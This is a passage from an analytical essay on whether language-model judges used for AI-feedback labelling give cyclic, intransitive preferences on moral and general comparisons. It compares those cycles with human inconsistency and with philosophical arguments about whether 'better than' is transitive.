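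Each principle had only one violation at each severity level, and people, not the models, assigned the principles and severity levels. If a model treats the ambassador's joke as rude rather than disloyal, its choices don't show how it ranks loyalty. These labels don't affect whether a model's choices among three sentences form a cycle.

The researchers used one prompt, and since wording changes verdicts, another prompt might produce different cycles. The violations were also brief descriptions of other people's conduct, whereas developers who collect AI feedback usually ask a model to compare two long answers from an assistant. Nobody seems to have measured how often moral comparisons of such answers form cycles.

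### Cycles in general answer grading

Results are similar when judges grade ordinary text. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) took eight summaries of each of 30 news articles and had four judges compare every pair, asking separately about coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

Depending on the judge and the question, 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cycles, but 33% to 67% of articles had at least one. When Llama 3.1 70B judged fluency, 3.3% of triples were cycles and 67% of articles had at least one.

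Both figures can be true because eight summaries make 56 triples, any of which can form a cycle. If 3.3% of triples are cycles, an article has nearly two on average. If cycles occurred independently across triples, about 85% of articles would have at least one.

The actual share is lower because cycles come in clusters. Suppose a judge ranks eight summaries consistently, except that it prefers the worst to the best. That one verdict forms a cycle with each of the six summaries in between. In Gupta and Kumar's study, the most extreme article had cycles on 30.4% of its triples, slightly more than coin flips would produce, while the typical article had few or none.

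The moral results follow the same pattern, as the table shows.

| Comparisons | Options in a set | Triples in a set | Triples that are cycles | Sets with at least one cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral violations (Wasson and colleagues) | 7 | 35 | 1.9% | 40% |
| News summaries (Gupta and Kumar) | 8 | 56 | 0.8–4.1% | 33–67% |
| Coin flips | 7 | 35 | 25% | 99.8% |

Moral comparisons therefore don't seem to form cycles much more often than comparisons of summaries do. The two studies used different models and methods, so a modest difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

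How a developer collects labels determines which of the two rates matters. If the judge sees only two answers to each prompt, as in the original constitutional method, those answers cannot form a cycle. If it ranks eight answers to each prompt by comparing every pair, cycles in 2% of triples could affect about half of the prompts.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) studied how cycles depend on the quality of the answers. They had GPT-4 Turbo compare answers from three models at a time on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions for chatbots. They showed it each pair in both orders and averaged the results. The judge violated transitivity on 3.98% of instructions when the three models differed widely in ability, and on 8.45% when they were similar.

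These figures are higher than the others partly because of how the researchers treated ties. They counted any probability between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie, and a tie can break transitivity without a cycle. For example, the judge may tie A with B and B with C, but prefer A to C. Their rule counts this as a violation, although it's what one would expect if A is slightly better than B and B slightly better than C.

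Allowing ties also raises the violation rate expected by chance. With three possible results for each of the three pairs, there are 27 possible sets of verdicts, and 14 of them violate the rule. A judge that picked win, tie or loss at random would violate it 52% of the time. When Xu and colleagues dropped the tie rule, the violation rate fell to between 0.25% and 2.86%, close to the rates for moral violations and news summaries.

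The tie rule mattered even more for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which violated transitivity on more than 20% of instructions with the rule and less than 2% without it. The model mostly chose answers by their position, so averaging the two orders left many probabilities close to 0.50, where the rule counts them as ties. The researchers suggest that other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers, determined which side of 0.50 each probability fell on. A poor judge can therefore produce very few cycles, for example by always picking the longer text.

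When GPT-4 Turbo judged answers from three similar models, 67 of its 68 violations were on instructions where at least one of the three verdicts changed with the order of the answers. The other was among the 217 instructions where all three verdicts stayed the same in both orders.

Averaging also removed cycles from these results. Xu and colleagues found none among 20 models when they averaged the judge's preferences over all the instructions. When they instead used a single query with a random order for each comparison, they found a cycle: Qwen1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, Yi 34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5 72B.

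### Do more capable models form fewer cycles?

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gave 23 language models pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked which state of the world the model would prefer. More capable models were less likely to have preferences that formed a cycle, and for the largest models the probability fell below 1%. The paper concludes that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

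This result is closer to Wasson and colleagues' numbers than the two papers' opposite-sounding conclusions suggest. GPT-5.2 produced cycles on 2 of 420 moral triples, or 0.5%, which is also below 1%. The papers differ mostly in how much consistency they require. Wasson and colleagues count a whole set of seven options as a failure if it contains a single cycle. The 500 outcomes contain about 20.7 million triples, so a model with cycles on just 1% of them would have about 207,000 cycles and fall far short of a complete ranking.

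The remaining difference between the studies may come partly from how far apart the options are. Almost any judge will rank a kayak above an asteroid strike, and an outcome that extreme is unlikely to be part of a cycle. Wasson and colleagues grouped violations whose severity was within about one point on a five-point scale, which should make close calls and cycles more likely. Most comparisons among the 500 outcomes also aren't moral ones, so the study that used them is only indirect evidence about moral labels.

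Mazeika and colleagues also averaged the results from the two option orders before looking for cycles, while Wasson and colleagues tested each order separately. If a model always picks "A", averaging gives a probability of 0.50, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as indifference. For example, GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently preferred $10,000 to the car and the car to $1,000.

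The example is good evidence of indifference on that pair. But Yin and colleagues found that a flip can also hide a real preference, so it's risky to treat every flip as indifference. Combining the orders measures how coherent a model's preferences are once most of the position bias is removed, not how coherent its labels would be in a single order.

How cycles are measured may matter too. Mazeika and colleagues report the probability of a cycle in sampled preferences, which depends on how decisive a model is. If a judge has one fixed ranking and follows it with probability 0.70 on every pair, a random draw of one verdict per pair among three options will form a cycle 21% of the time. The figure is 9% at a probability of 0.90 and 1% at 0.99, though the judge satisfies the weak utility model in all three cases.

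Some of the improvement in larger models could therefore come from greater decisiveness, which Mazeika and colleagues also observed, rather than from a better underlying ranking. Decisiveness can't explain all of the improvement, because a decisive model with no ranking would still form cycles about 25% of the time.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested the claim about scale with 100 statements from the same list. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each statement, then compared each of the seven versions, including the original, with 30 other statements, in both orders. If a model prefers a stronger version to the original, and the original to some other statement, it should also prefer the stronger version to that other statement.

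When models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. But the win rate against the other statements rose or held steady at every step in only 59.5% of cases. This second percentage did not rise steadily with model size. With reasoning off, it was 25.3% for GPT-5.4 Nano, 54.1% for GPT-5.4 Mini and 41.3% for the full GPT-5.4.

That is good evidence against a simple link between size and coherence, but it doesn't mean that 40% of the comparisons were cycles. A ladder fails if the win rate slips at even one step, for example from 0.50 to 0.48. If slips were independent, a slip at one in 12 steps would be enough to produce the 59.5%. Many slips also create no cycle because they leave the majority verdict unchanged, as when a win rate falls from 0.90 to 0.85.

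The results varied a lot by subject. With reasoning off, models avoided a slip in 68% of cases for statements about life and species, 40% for religion and 38% for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training data, which would make coherence weakest on contested values. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. People may also find it harder to write evenly spaced steps about religious freedom than about saving lives.

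## What causes cycles, and is a cycle always a mistake?

A judge's verdicts can form a cycle because of random error, because of position bias, or because the judge applies several principles that rank the options differently. Random error and position bias are faults in the judge. Conflicting principles can produce a cycle even when the judge applies each of them correctly.

### Random error

Suppose a judge ranks three answers A, B and C but doesn't always choose according to its ranking. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it might pick A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% and A over C 84%. If it judges each pair once, the three verdicts will form a cycle about 15% of the time. If the answers are further apart, so that it picks A over B and B over C 95% of the time, the verdicts form a cycle only 0.5% of the time. Random error therefore produces cycles mainly among near-ties.

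Under this model, a cycle is equally likely to run in either direction, and in the example each direction occurs 7.6% of the time. One direction requires a single unlikely verdict (C over A), while the other requires two verdicts that are each more likely than that one (B over A and C over B).

Wasson and colleagues read the judge's probabilities directly, which removes this noise but not the effects of incidental wording. A stray word in an option's description may lead the judge to give that option a probability of 0.51 every time. Three such results can form a cycle even when the judge has almost no preference among the options.

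### Position bias

A judge that always picks the first option will produce a cycle if a developer shows it A then B, B then C, and C then A, because it will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the developer shows the last pair as A then C, the same judge ranks them A, B, C. If the order within each pair is random, the judge produces a cycle 25% of the time, the same rate as coin flips.

Position bias can also produce a cycle in a judge that has a real ranking. Suppose a judge's stance is 0.10 for A over B, 0.10 for B over C and 0.20 for A over C, and its order effect is 0.30 toward the first option.

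| Pairs as shown | Verdicts, with probabilities |
|---|---|
| A–B, B–C, C–A | A over B (0.70), B over C (0.70), C over A (0.55) |
| B–A, C–B, A–C | B over A (0.60), C over B (0.60), A over C (0.75) |
| Average of both orders | A over B (0.55), B over C (0.55), A over C (0.60) |

Each set of single-order verdicts forms a cycle, and the two cycles run in opposite directions. Averaging the two orders recovers the ranking.

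Xu and colleagues found evidence of this effect in general answer grading. Averaging over both orders reduced GPT-4 Turbo's violations of transitivity by 17% to 44% compared with picking one order at random. Some of that reduction may come from averaging out noise, since the random-order version used fewer queries. The reduction is still better evidence than their finding that nearly all violations involved a verdict that changed with the order. Near-ties alone could explain that finding, because they make both order flips and cycles more likely.

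### Conflicting principles

Suppose a woman asks an assistant to help her persuade her elderly father to stop driving. Answer A is a blunt message that lists his recent mistakes. Answer B suggests that she ask his doctor to raise the subject. Answer C is a warm letter, ready to send, that invents a new law about older drivers. The judge applies three principles.

| Principle | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
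|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Kindness | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Helpfulness | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | none | A | B | C |

Each principle ranks the answers without a cycle, but two of the three principles favour A over B, two favour B over C, and two favour C over A. Condorcet described this problem for voters in 1785. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) notes that a single person who compares options on three criteria can end up with the same cycle.

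Bai and colleagues drew one principle at random for each comparison. If their constitution had contained only these three, and the judge had applied each one perfectly, it would have chosen A over B, B over C and C over A, each with probability two-thirds. These probabilities satisfy the random utility model, because using each of the three rankings a third of the time produces them. They fail the weak utility model, because every possible ranking contradicts at least one of these majority preferences.

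Two-thirds is also the highest probability that a mixture of rankings can give each choice in an evenly balanced cycle of three options. Wasson and colleagues give an inequality that every such mixture must satisfy. For three options, it implies that the probabilities around a cycle add up to at most 2, and here they add up to exactly 2. If the judge instead considered all three principles every time and went with the majority, each probability would be 1 and the total would be 3. That judge would fail both models, so failing the random utility model doesn't rule out a principled cause.

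Changing how a judge combines rankings may not prevent cycles. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) treats Condorcet's problem as a special case of Arrow's impossibility theorem, which applies to rules that combine several rankings of three or more options. Such a rule will sometimes fail to produce a ranking if it respects unanimous preferences, compares each pair without regard to the other options, and never lets one voter decide everything. A judge that is given two answers at a time can't take the others into account. If it uses only how each principle ranks the answers, it risks a cycle unless one principle always decides the result.

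A judge can avoid cycles by considering how much better one answer is on each principle. If it scores every answer for honesty, kindness and helpfulness and adds the scores with fixed weights, the totals always give a ranking, though somebody has to choose the weights. *Transitivity, contextuality and decision making* (Sulis, 2025) also closely links transitivity to additive strategies like this.

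### How to tell the causes apart

Three checks can separate these causes.

| Check | Random error | Position bias | Conflicting principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same prompts | The cycle comes and goes, in both directions | The cycle returns | The cycle returns, mostly in one direction |
| Swap the order within every pair | No consistent effect | The cycle reverses or disappears | The cycle stays |
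| Ask about one principle at a time | Cycles remain | Cycles remain | Each principle gives a ranking |

Even a judge that picks its principles at random produces a recognisable pattern. In the driving example, its single verdicts would form a cycle in the table's direction 30% of the time and in the reverse direction only 4% of the time, whereas noise around a single ranking would produce both cycles equally often.

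The checks can mislead a developer who uses only one of them. A cycle caused by a prompt's wording persists when the same prompt is repeated, so the developer needs to reword the prompt to find the cause. Separate rankings for honesty, kindness and helpfulness don't prove that a conflict between them caused the cycle, so the developer should also check that combining the rankings reproduces the judge's overall verdicts.

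No published study seems to apply all three checks to moral comparisons. Swapping the order changed most of Wasson and colleagues' results, so position probably contributed to many of the cycles they found. Xu and colleagues suggest that some cycles come from hidden criteria in the judge's reasoning, which can lead it to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A when the answers are similar. That is plausible, but when the three models were similar, almost every violation involved an order flip.

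### The case for an ordering

If a cycle remains after all of these checks, the judge may still have made a mistake. That depends on whether "morally better than" has to be transitive, which philosophers dispute.

The best-known argument against cyclic preferences is the money pump. Gustafsson illustrates it with a job candidate in 1955 who can choose among three contracts:

- A is a full professorship at $5,000.
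- B is an associate professorship at $5,500.
- C is an assistant professorship at $6,000.

The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because the higher rank is worth a small loss of pay. But C pays so much more than A that the candidate prefers C to A. The candidate starts with A, and the dean offers to replace it with C for a $20 bribe. The dean then offers B for another $20, and A for another $20. The candidate prefers each new contract to the last, so accepts every offer and ends up with the original contract and $60 less.

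A candidate who knew what was coming could avoid this by paying $20 for C and stopping. Taking B would lead to buying back A, for $60 in total, and the candidate would rather keep C. Gustafsson concedes that foresight defeats the standard argument but defends other versions that work against people who plan ahead, such as the one in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020). *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) questions whether being exploitable proves that someone is irrational, and points out that nobody can exploit a person who makes a plan and sticks to it.

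The money pump is a weak argument about moral labels because the judge doesn't own the answers or pay to exchange them. A more relevant problem arises when a developer looks for the best of several answers by comparing two at a time and discarding the loser. *Rethinking the Good* (Temkin, 2014) gives the example of choosing among seven cars this way, and explains that the method is legitimate only if "better than" is transitive. With the cycle from the driving example, the order of the comparisons determines the winner. Starting with A and B leads to C, starting with B and C leads to A, and starting with C and A leads to B.

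A deeper argument for transitivity is that each option has its own amount of goodness, and one option is better than another if it has more. Larry Temkin calls this the Internal Aspects View. It guarantees transitivity because "more than" is transitive for numbers. A reward model has the same structure, since it scores each answer separately.

### The case against an ordering

Temkin and Stuart Rachels have argued against transitivity using chains of small trade-offs. Rachels (1998) starts with one year of excruciating agony. Each later outcome lasts 100 times as long as the one before, but the pain is slightly milder. After 25 steps, the chain reaches 10⁵⁰ years of mild pain. Each step seems to make things worse, because the added duration outweighs the slight drop in intensity. But the mild pain at the end seems better than the agony at the start, so the judgments form a cycle.

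Temkin has asked thousands of people in his audiences a similar pair of questions. One is whether a pain is better than a slightly milder one that lasts two, three or five times as long. The other is whether one extra mosquito bite a month throughout a very long life is better than two years of torture. He estimates that more than 95% say yes to each. A show of hands at a philosophy lecture is informal evidence, but the answers are not surprising.

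Temkin thinks cycles arise because different factors matter in different comparisons. It seems right to multiply intensity by duration when two pains are almost equally intense, but not when one is torture and the other is a mosquito bite. If he is right, an outcome has no fixed amount of goodness to compare with every alternative, so there is no reason to expect a ranking. Temkin used to conclude that "better than" isn't transitive. He now makes the weaker claim that transitivity and the two judgments about pain can't all be true, and that giving up any of them has serious drawbacks.

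One reply is that the chain might never reach mild pain. If each drop in intensity is smaller than the last, the pain could keep getting milder forever without falling below a certain level, as in Zeno's paradox of Achilles and the tortoise. *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* (Carlson) shows that the argument can easily avoid this problem by making every drop the same size. The chain then reaches mild pain in a finite number of steps, and the judgments about each step are just as plausible.

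Nebel (2018) gives a much stronger reply in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*. He takes a similar chain, in which the pain lasts twice as long at each step, and adds three years of ecstasy to every life. He supposes that this is just enough to make the first life, which has one year of agony, neutral overall. Each life still seems worse than the one before. The fourth has eight years of severe pain and is clearly bad. Anything worse than a bad life is also bad, so every later life is bad, including the last. But the first life seems worse than the last, so it must be bad too, which contradicts the assumption that it was neutral.

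Nebel's argument requires only that anything worse than something bad is also bad, not that "worse than" is transitive. That premise is very hard to deny, so the argument gives good reason to reject at least one of the judgments about pain, though it doesn't show which one.

There are several explanations of why the mistaken judgment seems convincing. *Heuristics and biases in a purported counterexample* attributes the cycle to a mental shortcut based on similarity. When two pains differ only slightly in intensity, people may ignore the difference and decide by duration, and over a series of comparisons the ignored differences can add up to a large one. Nebel tentatively compares the chain to the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, also argues that at least some of these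 chains depend on vagueness.

### Options that can't be ranked

Some pairs may also have no better option, even though the two options aren't equally good. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, give the example of whether Einstein or Bach was the greater genius. There is no fixed way to weigh physics against music, so reasonable people can weigh them differently.

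Two answers can be incomparable without being tied. If they were exactly equally good, removing one slightly rude word from the first would make it better than the second. If they are incomparable, the first may still not be better than the second after that small improvement.

Hájek and Rabinowicz say that one option is better than another only if every reasonable ranking puts it higher, and "almost better" if nearly every reasonable ranking does. On these definitions, "better" is transitive but "almost better" isn't.

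Extending the driving example to 26 options shows how this works. Suppose there are 26 reasonable rankings. The first runs from A to Z, the second from B to Z and then A, the third from C to Z and then A and B, and so on. A ranks above B in 25 of the 26, B above C in 25, and so on down to Z, which ranks above A in 25. So every option is almost better than the next, with Z followed by A, but no option is better than any other.

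Hájek and Rabinowicz suggest that people often mistake "almost better" for "better", or feel forced to describe it that way. A judge that must answer A or B cannot distinguish the two in its label. If it sides with 25 of the 26 rankings each time, its labels will form a cycle that looks like firm, contradictory preferences. Each label would be a sensible response to a forced choice, but it would be a mistake to read it as a claim that one answer is better.

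Developers still shouldn't assume that a judge's cycles reveal something about morality. *Intransitivity Is Invisible*, a blog post about Temkin's work, argues that an apparent cycle is more likely to be an error, because moral intuitions are so error-prone that they would form cycles about as often as they do even if moral truth were transitive. The post gives no data for that rate, but the argument is stronger for language-model judges, whose moral verdicts often change when the options swap places.

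### What the label is for

Whether a cycle counts as a mistake also depends on which of Coyne's three roles the label plays: extending the designers' judgment, providing evidence or exercising authority.

Designers who always put honesty first would rank the answers about the father A, B, C. A judge meant to extend their judgment would be misapplying their view if it returned a cycle. But designers who wrote down three principles without prioritizing them may have no ranking of the answers for the judge to follow. In that case, the cycle reveals a gap in the constitution. Coyne holds that designers may overrule annotators whose only job is to extend the designers' views, so the designers can choose an answer themselves and add a rule about priority.

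If a label is evidence about which answer is morally better, and "better than" is transitive, then at least one label in every cycle is false. If the answers are incomparable, all of the labels may be false. Either way, the developer shouldn't accept every label in the cycle as true.

A label can also be evidence of what a community believes, and then a cycle may be accurate. If a third of the public held each of the three rankings in the driving example, majorities would prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. For this kind of evidence, Coyne recommends recording the share of people on each side. A soft label of 0.67 does that, whereas a hard label omits the minority's share. A standard reward model fitted to the three soft labels would give all three answers the same score. This doesn't favour any of the three groups, but it loses the majority preferences, which only a training method that allows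 cyclic preferences could preserve.

People with authority can settle a question without claiming to have found the correct answer. A legislature whose votes form a cycle hasn't made a factual error, but it still has to choose, and the order of the votes can determine the outcome. A fair procedure would therefore fix that order, or a rule for breaking cycles, in advance.

Coyne describes a version of constitutional AI in which a representative group of the public chooses the principles and a language model applies them. If those principles produce a cycle, the group hasn't decided which of the three answers should win. If the judge breaks the cycle according to its own moral view, or a developer breaks it by choosing the order of the comparisons, that judge or developer is making a decision the public didn't delegate to them.

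## Are people inconsistent in the same ways?

A developer who stops using AI-feedback labels usually has to get labels from people instead. A model's inconsistency is a reason to switch only if people judge the same comparisons more consistently. Few studies have given people and language models the same test, and some faults have the same name in both even though they were measured with quite different tests.

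### Cycles among moral principles

*(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* (Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 28 people had transitive moral preferences. Everyone's choices were consistent with both the weak utility model (one ranking plus noise) and the random utility model (a mixture of rankings). A stricter version of the weak utility model, which allows very little noise, performed poorly.

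Wasson and colleagues tested language models on the same seven moral principles, and the models often failed these tests. These people look far more coherent, but much of the gap comes from how the two studies ran the tests. A person gives an answer, not a probability, so researchers have to estimate the probability from repeated choices. According to Wasson and colleagues, the human study also pooled choices across different items. The language-model study applied an exact test to each set of 21 comparisons separately.

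The fairer comparison is with the models' averaged probabilities.

| | Weak utility model | Random utility model | Model allowing little noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, pooled | 28 of 28 | 28 of 28 | Performed poorly |
| Language models, pooled | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Language models, set by set | 36 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 8 of 60 |

After pooling, four of the five language models show the same pattern as people. Only Llama 4 differs.

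Even the two pooled rows don't use quite the same standard, because a test based on a sample of choices has to allow for chance. Suppose a person picks A over B, B over C, and C over A with probability 0.55 each, and answers each question 20 times. The expected result on each pair is 11 out of 20, but someone with no preference would get 11 or more on a given pair 41% of the time, so no sensible statistical test would treat this result as proof of a cycle. A test that used the exact probabilities would find a cycle, because all three are above 0.50.

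Sampling also makes the test of the random utility model easier to pass. A judge with probabilities of 0.99 for A over B, 0.99 for B over C and 0.97 for A over C narrowly fails the exact test. But if it answered each question 20 times, there is a 36% chance that all 60 answers would follow the ranking ABC and so fit the model perfectly. Llama 4 might also have passed a test with this kind of tolerance if its averages were close to 0.50.

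The 28 passes don't show on their own that people were consulting a ranking, because someone who tossed a coin for every choice would also pass both tests. Their choice probabilities would be 0.50 on every pair. That satisfies the weak utility model, because the choices follow any given ranking half the time, and the random utility model, because an even mixture of all possible rankings gives the same probabilities. There is some other evidence that people were consulting a ranking, since Wasson and colleagues report that most participants ranked violations of physical care as worst and violations of loyalty as least bad, and people tossing coins would not agree on that.

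The failure of the low-noise model also doesn't show that people keep changing their minds. Suppose someone always judges that throwing a cat across a room is worse than cheating in a marathon, and always judges that hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler is less bad than cheating in an exam. When the two items are pooled, this person ranks physical care above fairness half the time, even though neither verdict changes. The same thing happened with GPT-5.2, which passed the high-certainty model in 6 of its 12 separate sets but failed it after averaging.

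Researchers could settle the question by sampling as many answers per pair from each language model as each person gave, pooling them in the same way and running the same statistical test. Until somebody does this, we have little reason to believe that people form moral cycles less often than the better language models.

Even consistent people can produce inconsistent labels when their answers are combined. Regenwetter and colleagues describe the differences between individuals as extreme. If a developer collects each label from a different annotator, the dataset mixes many people's rankings, and the majority preferences can form a cycle even though no annotator's preferences do. A single judge model avoids that particular problem.

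### Noise or a cyclic preference?

People do produce cycles when they compare other things. In *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research*, 94 university students compared motives in pairs and could call the two equally important. On average, students violated transitivity in 4% of triples. About 60% of them had no violations, and the highest rate for any student was 55%, about what random answers would produce when ties are allowed.

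Xu and colleagues counted violations by the same rule when GPT-4 Turbo compared answers to general instructions, and found rates of 4.0% to 8.5%. The students judged different material and could declare a tie, whereas Xu and colleagues inferred ties from probabilities close to 0.50. Still, these figures give no evidence that people are much more consistent.

People's choices can be unstable without being cyclic. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* reports on people with damage to part of the frontal lobe, who chose between works of art, brands and gambles. In each category, they made the same ten choices 15 times. Their answers often varied between repetitions, but the answers of everyone with this damage, and of most participants overall, fitted a probabilistic model of transitivity.

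It is harder to tell whether the cycles that remain are accidents. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, use response times to find out. Their framework gives every pair of options a strength of preference v(x, y), which is positive if the person prefers x to y and negative if the person prefers y. The person picks x whenever

v(x, y) + noise > 0

If v(x, y) is the difference between two scores, u(x) − u(y), the underlying preference is transitive, as in the Bradley-Terry model. But the framework also allows v(A, B), v(B, C) and v(C, A) to all be positive, which makes the preference itself cyclic.

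Choices alone often can't distinguish a person who has no consistent ranking from one who has a ranking but whose choices include noise that violates the usual assumptions. Response times help because people usually take longer to choose between options they value almost equally, and noise can most easily reverse those choices. If noise causes most cycles, a cycle should usually contain at least one slow choice.

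Alós-Ferrer and colleagues first tried a rough version of this idea on data from two existing lottery experiments. They called a choice fast if the person's average time for it was below that person's median time across all decisions.

| Experiment | Possible cycles that occurred | Share of those with only fast choices |
|---|---|---|
| Davis-Stober and colleagues | 20.6% | 54.4% |
| Kalenscher and colleagues | 15.4% | 90.3% |

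These shares are only suggestive, because a person who clicks quickly without thinking also produces fast cycles, and fast choices may cluster on certain lotteries whether or not they form a cycle. The researchers' full method is stricter and counts a cycle as genuine only if choice frequencies and response times together reveal the direction of preference on every pair, whatever form the noise takes. They still find that a substantial proportion of the violations reflect cyclic preferences.

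Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, objected to how Kalenscher's team identified intransitive people. They argued that the team's index had no basis in a quantitative model of choice, and reclassified the participants using weak stochastic transitivity and a mixture of rankings. The method of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues is partly an answer to such objections, since it is meant to rule out mixtures of rankings as well as ordinary noise. It depends on the link between how quickly people choose and how strong their preference is, which a lot of evidence supports.

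In the most common cycles in the lottery data, people repeatedly gave up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, then accepted a much worse chance for a lot more money, which took them back to where they had started. Temkin's and Rachels' chains of slightly milder but longer pains have the same structure. This similarity makes it more plausible that some people have cyclic moral preferences too, but lotteries are very different from moral principles, and Regenwetter and colleagues found no sign of such cycles in their 28 participants.

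Researchers don't need response times to run a similar check on a language model, because its probabilities show which verdicts are close. A cycle of verdicts with probabilities of 0.95 would correspond to a cycle of fast choices, and a cycle with probabilities of 0.51 to a cycle of slow choices. Wasson and colleagues published the probabilities for all 60 of their choice sets, so anyone could sort their cycles this way.

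### Trading civilians against soldiers

Forced choices between two options reveal little about how people weigh one value against another. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) let people choose a compromise. They asked 1,745 people how a country that is certain to win a war should end it. Bombing civilians would make the enemy surrender sooner and save soldiers on both sides. In one scenario, the options were to kill no civilians and lose 4 million soldiers, kill 1 million civilians and lose 2 million soldiers, or kill 2 million civilians and lose no soldiers.

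Each person judged 21 scenarios with different numbers and then judged them again with different background facts. The researchers counted how often a person's choices violated the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preferences, which economists commonly use to test whether choices could come from maximising a single scale.

One example of a violation would be a person who refuses to kill 1 million civilians to save 6 million soldiers but, in the scenario above, kills 2 million civilians to save all 4 million soldiers instead of killing 1 million to save 2 million. The refusal implies that sparing 1 million civilians is better than saving 6 million soldiers, and therefore better than saving 4 million. But the second choice implies that saving 4 million soldiers is better than sparing 1 million civilians and saving 2 million soldiers, and therefore better than sparing the 1 million civilians alone.

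Between 71% and 78% of people, depending on the background facts, committed no violations across 21 scenarios. Random answers would have produced a median of 61 violations. Simulated people who responded to the numbers as the group did on average, but had no consistency of their own, committed a median of 45.

The headline figure slightly overstates how consistent people are, because anyone who always spares every civilian, or always saves every soldier, passes automatically. Among people who chose at least one compromise, 58% to 64% had no violations, which is still a high share.

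Some of this consistency could also come from a habit of choosing the middle of the range. Always doing so is equivalent to maximising the number of civilians spared multiplied by the number of soldiers saved, so a person who did it without any moral thought would pass or, because of rounding, nearly pass. But this habit can't fully explain people's choices, because they saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. Someone who always chose the middle would save the same share every time.

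People's judgments also changed when they should have. In the baseline version, the army had drafted the soldiers and the civilians had opposed the war. Guzmán and colleagues fitted a formula to the average answers, and it gave civilian lives a weight of 0.61 and soldiers' lives the remaining 0.39. The weight on civilians rose to 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered and fell to 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war. On every scenario, 69% of people avoided moving in the opposite direction. A good judge should also change its verdict for a moral reason and stay coherent while the reasons stay the same.

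The study didn't test language models, and it made consistency unusually easy. Both values were numbers of lives, and each option stated exactly how much of one had to be given up for the other. Nobody can state the tradeoff between loyalty and sanctity that exactly, so the result shows that people can trade off moral values coherently when the terms are clear, but not that they do so when comparing two chatbot answers.

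### Yes, no and doing nothing

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) is the best direct comparison between people and models. It compares how the form of a question affects the answers of people and of GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1.

| Study | People | Material | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 285, representative of the US | 13 moral dilemmas and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the common good | Models favoured inaction more than people did in the dilemmas, and were more altruistic in the conflicts |
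| 2 | 474 | Reworded versions of the dilemmas | Most models also leaned toward "no" |
| 3 | 491 | Everyday disputes adapted from "Am I the Asshole?" | Both biases appeared again |
| 4 | Models only | Three versions of Llama 3.1 | Only the chatbot version showed strong biases |

A preference for inaction is called omission bias, and people have it too. To measure it, researchers have to change which option requires action. Suppose your roommate needs help while you are on an important call, so helping means leaving the call. If you are already talking to your roommate and the call hasn't started, helping means staying where you are. Someone who cares only about the roommate's need and the importance of the call should give the same advice in both cases.

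*404 Media's Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

Those figures cast doubt on the finding that models are more altruistic than people. A model that helps 50% of the time when helping requires action and 99% of the time when it requires inaction looks much more altruistic on average than a person who helps 50% of the time in both cases. But the model is no more willing than the person to take action to help.

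Yes-no bias requires a different check. Answering "no" to "Do you leave the call to help?" could reflect omission bias or a preference for the word "no". Asking "Do you stay on the call rather than help?" separates the two, because the answer that favours inaction is now "yes".

According to the paper's abstract, most models leaned toward "no" and people did not. People did show a small effect, however. 404 Media reports that the gap between their "yes" and "no" answers on the everyday disputes averaged 4.6 percentage points, compared with 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models, or about two to seven times the human gap.

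An average over hundreds of people can hide individuals who lean strongly in opposite directions, so the 4.6 doesn't show that a typical person is that steady. Each model's figure, by contrast, describes a single respondent. Averaging is still an advantage of human labels for a developer, because opposite leanings roughly cancel across a large pool of annotators, while a judge model applies the same leaning to every question.

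In other settings, people also tend to answer "yes" to yes-or-no questions regardless of the truth, as Bhatt and Ivanova note in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*. One explanation is social pressure to agree with whoever is asking.

A lean toward "no" isn't a fixed trait of language models either. Among the newer models that Huang tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned heavily toward "no" without reasoning, but GPT-5.4-mini had an apparent bias of only +0.01, making it as balanced as people. GPT-5.4-mini still had a verdict attachment of +0.22. An ordinary pair of yes-or-no questions would miss the same tendency in people, so we can't tell from the human figure of 4.6 points whether people are drawn to the affirmative verdict.

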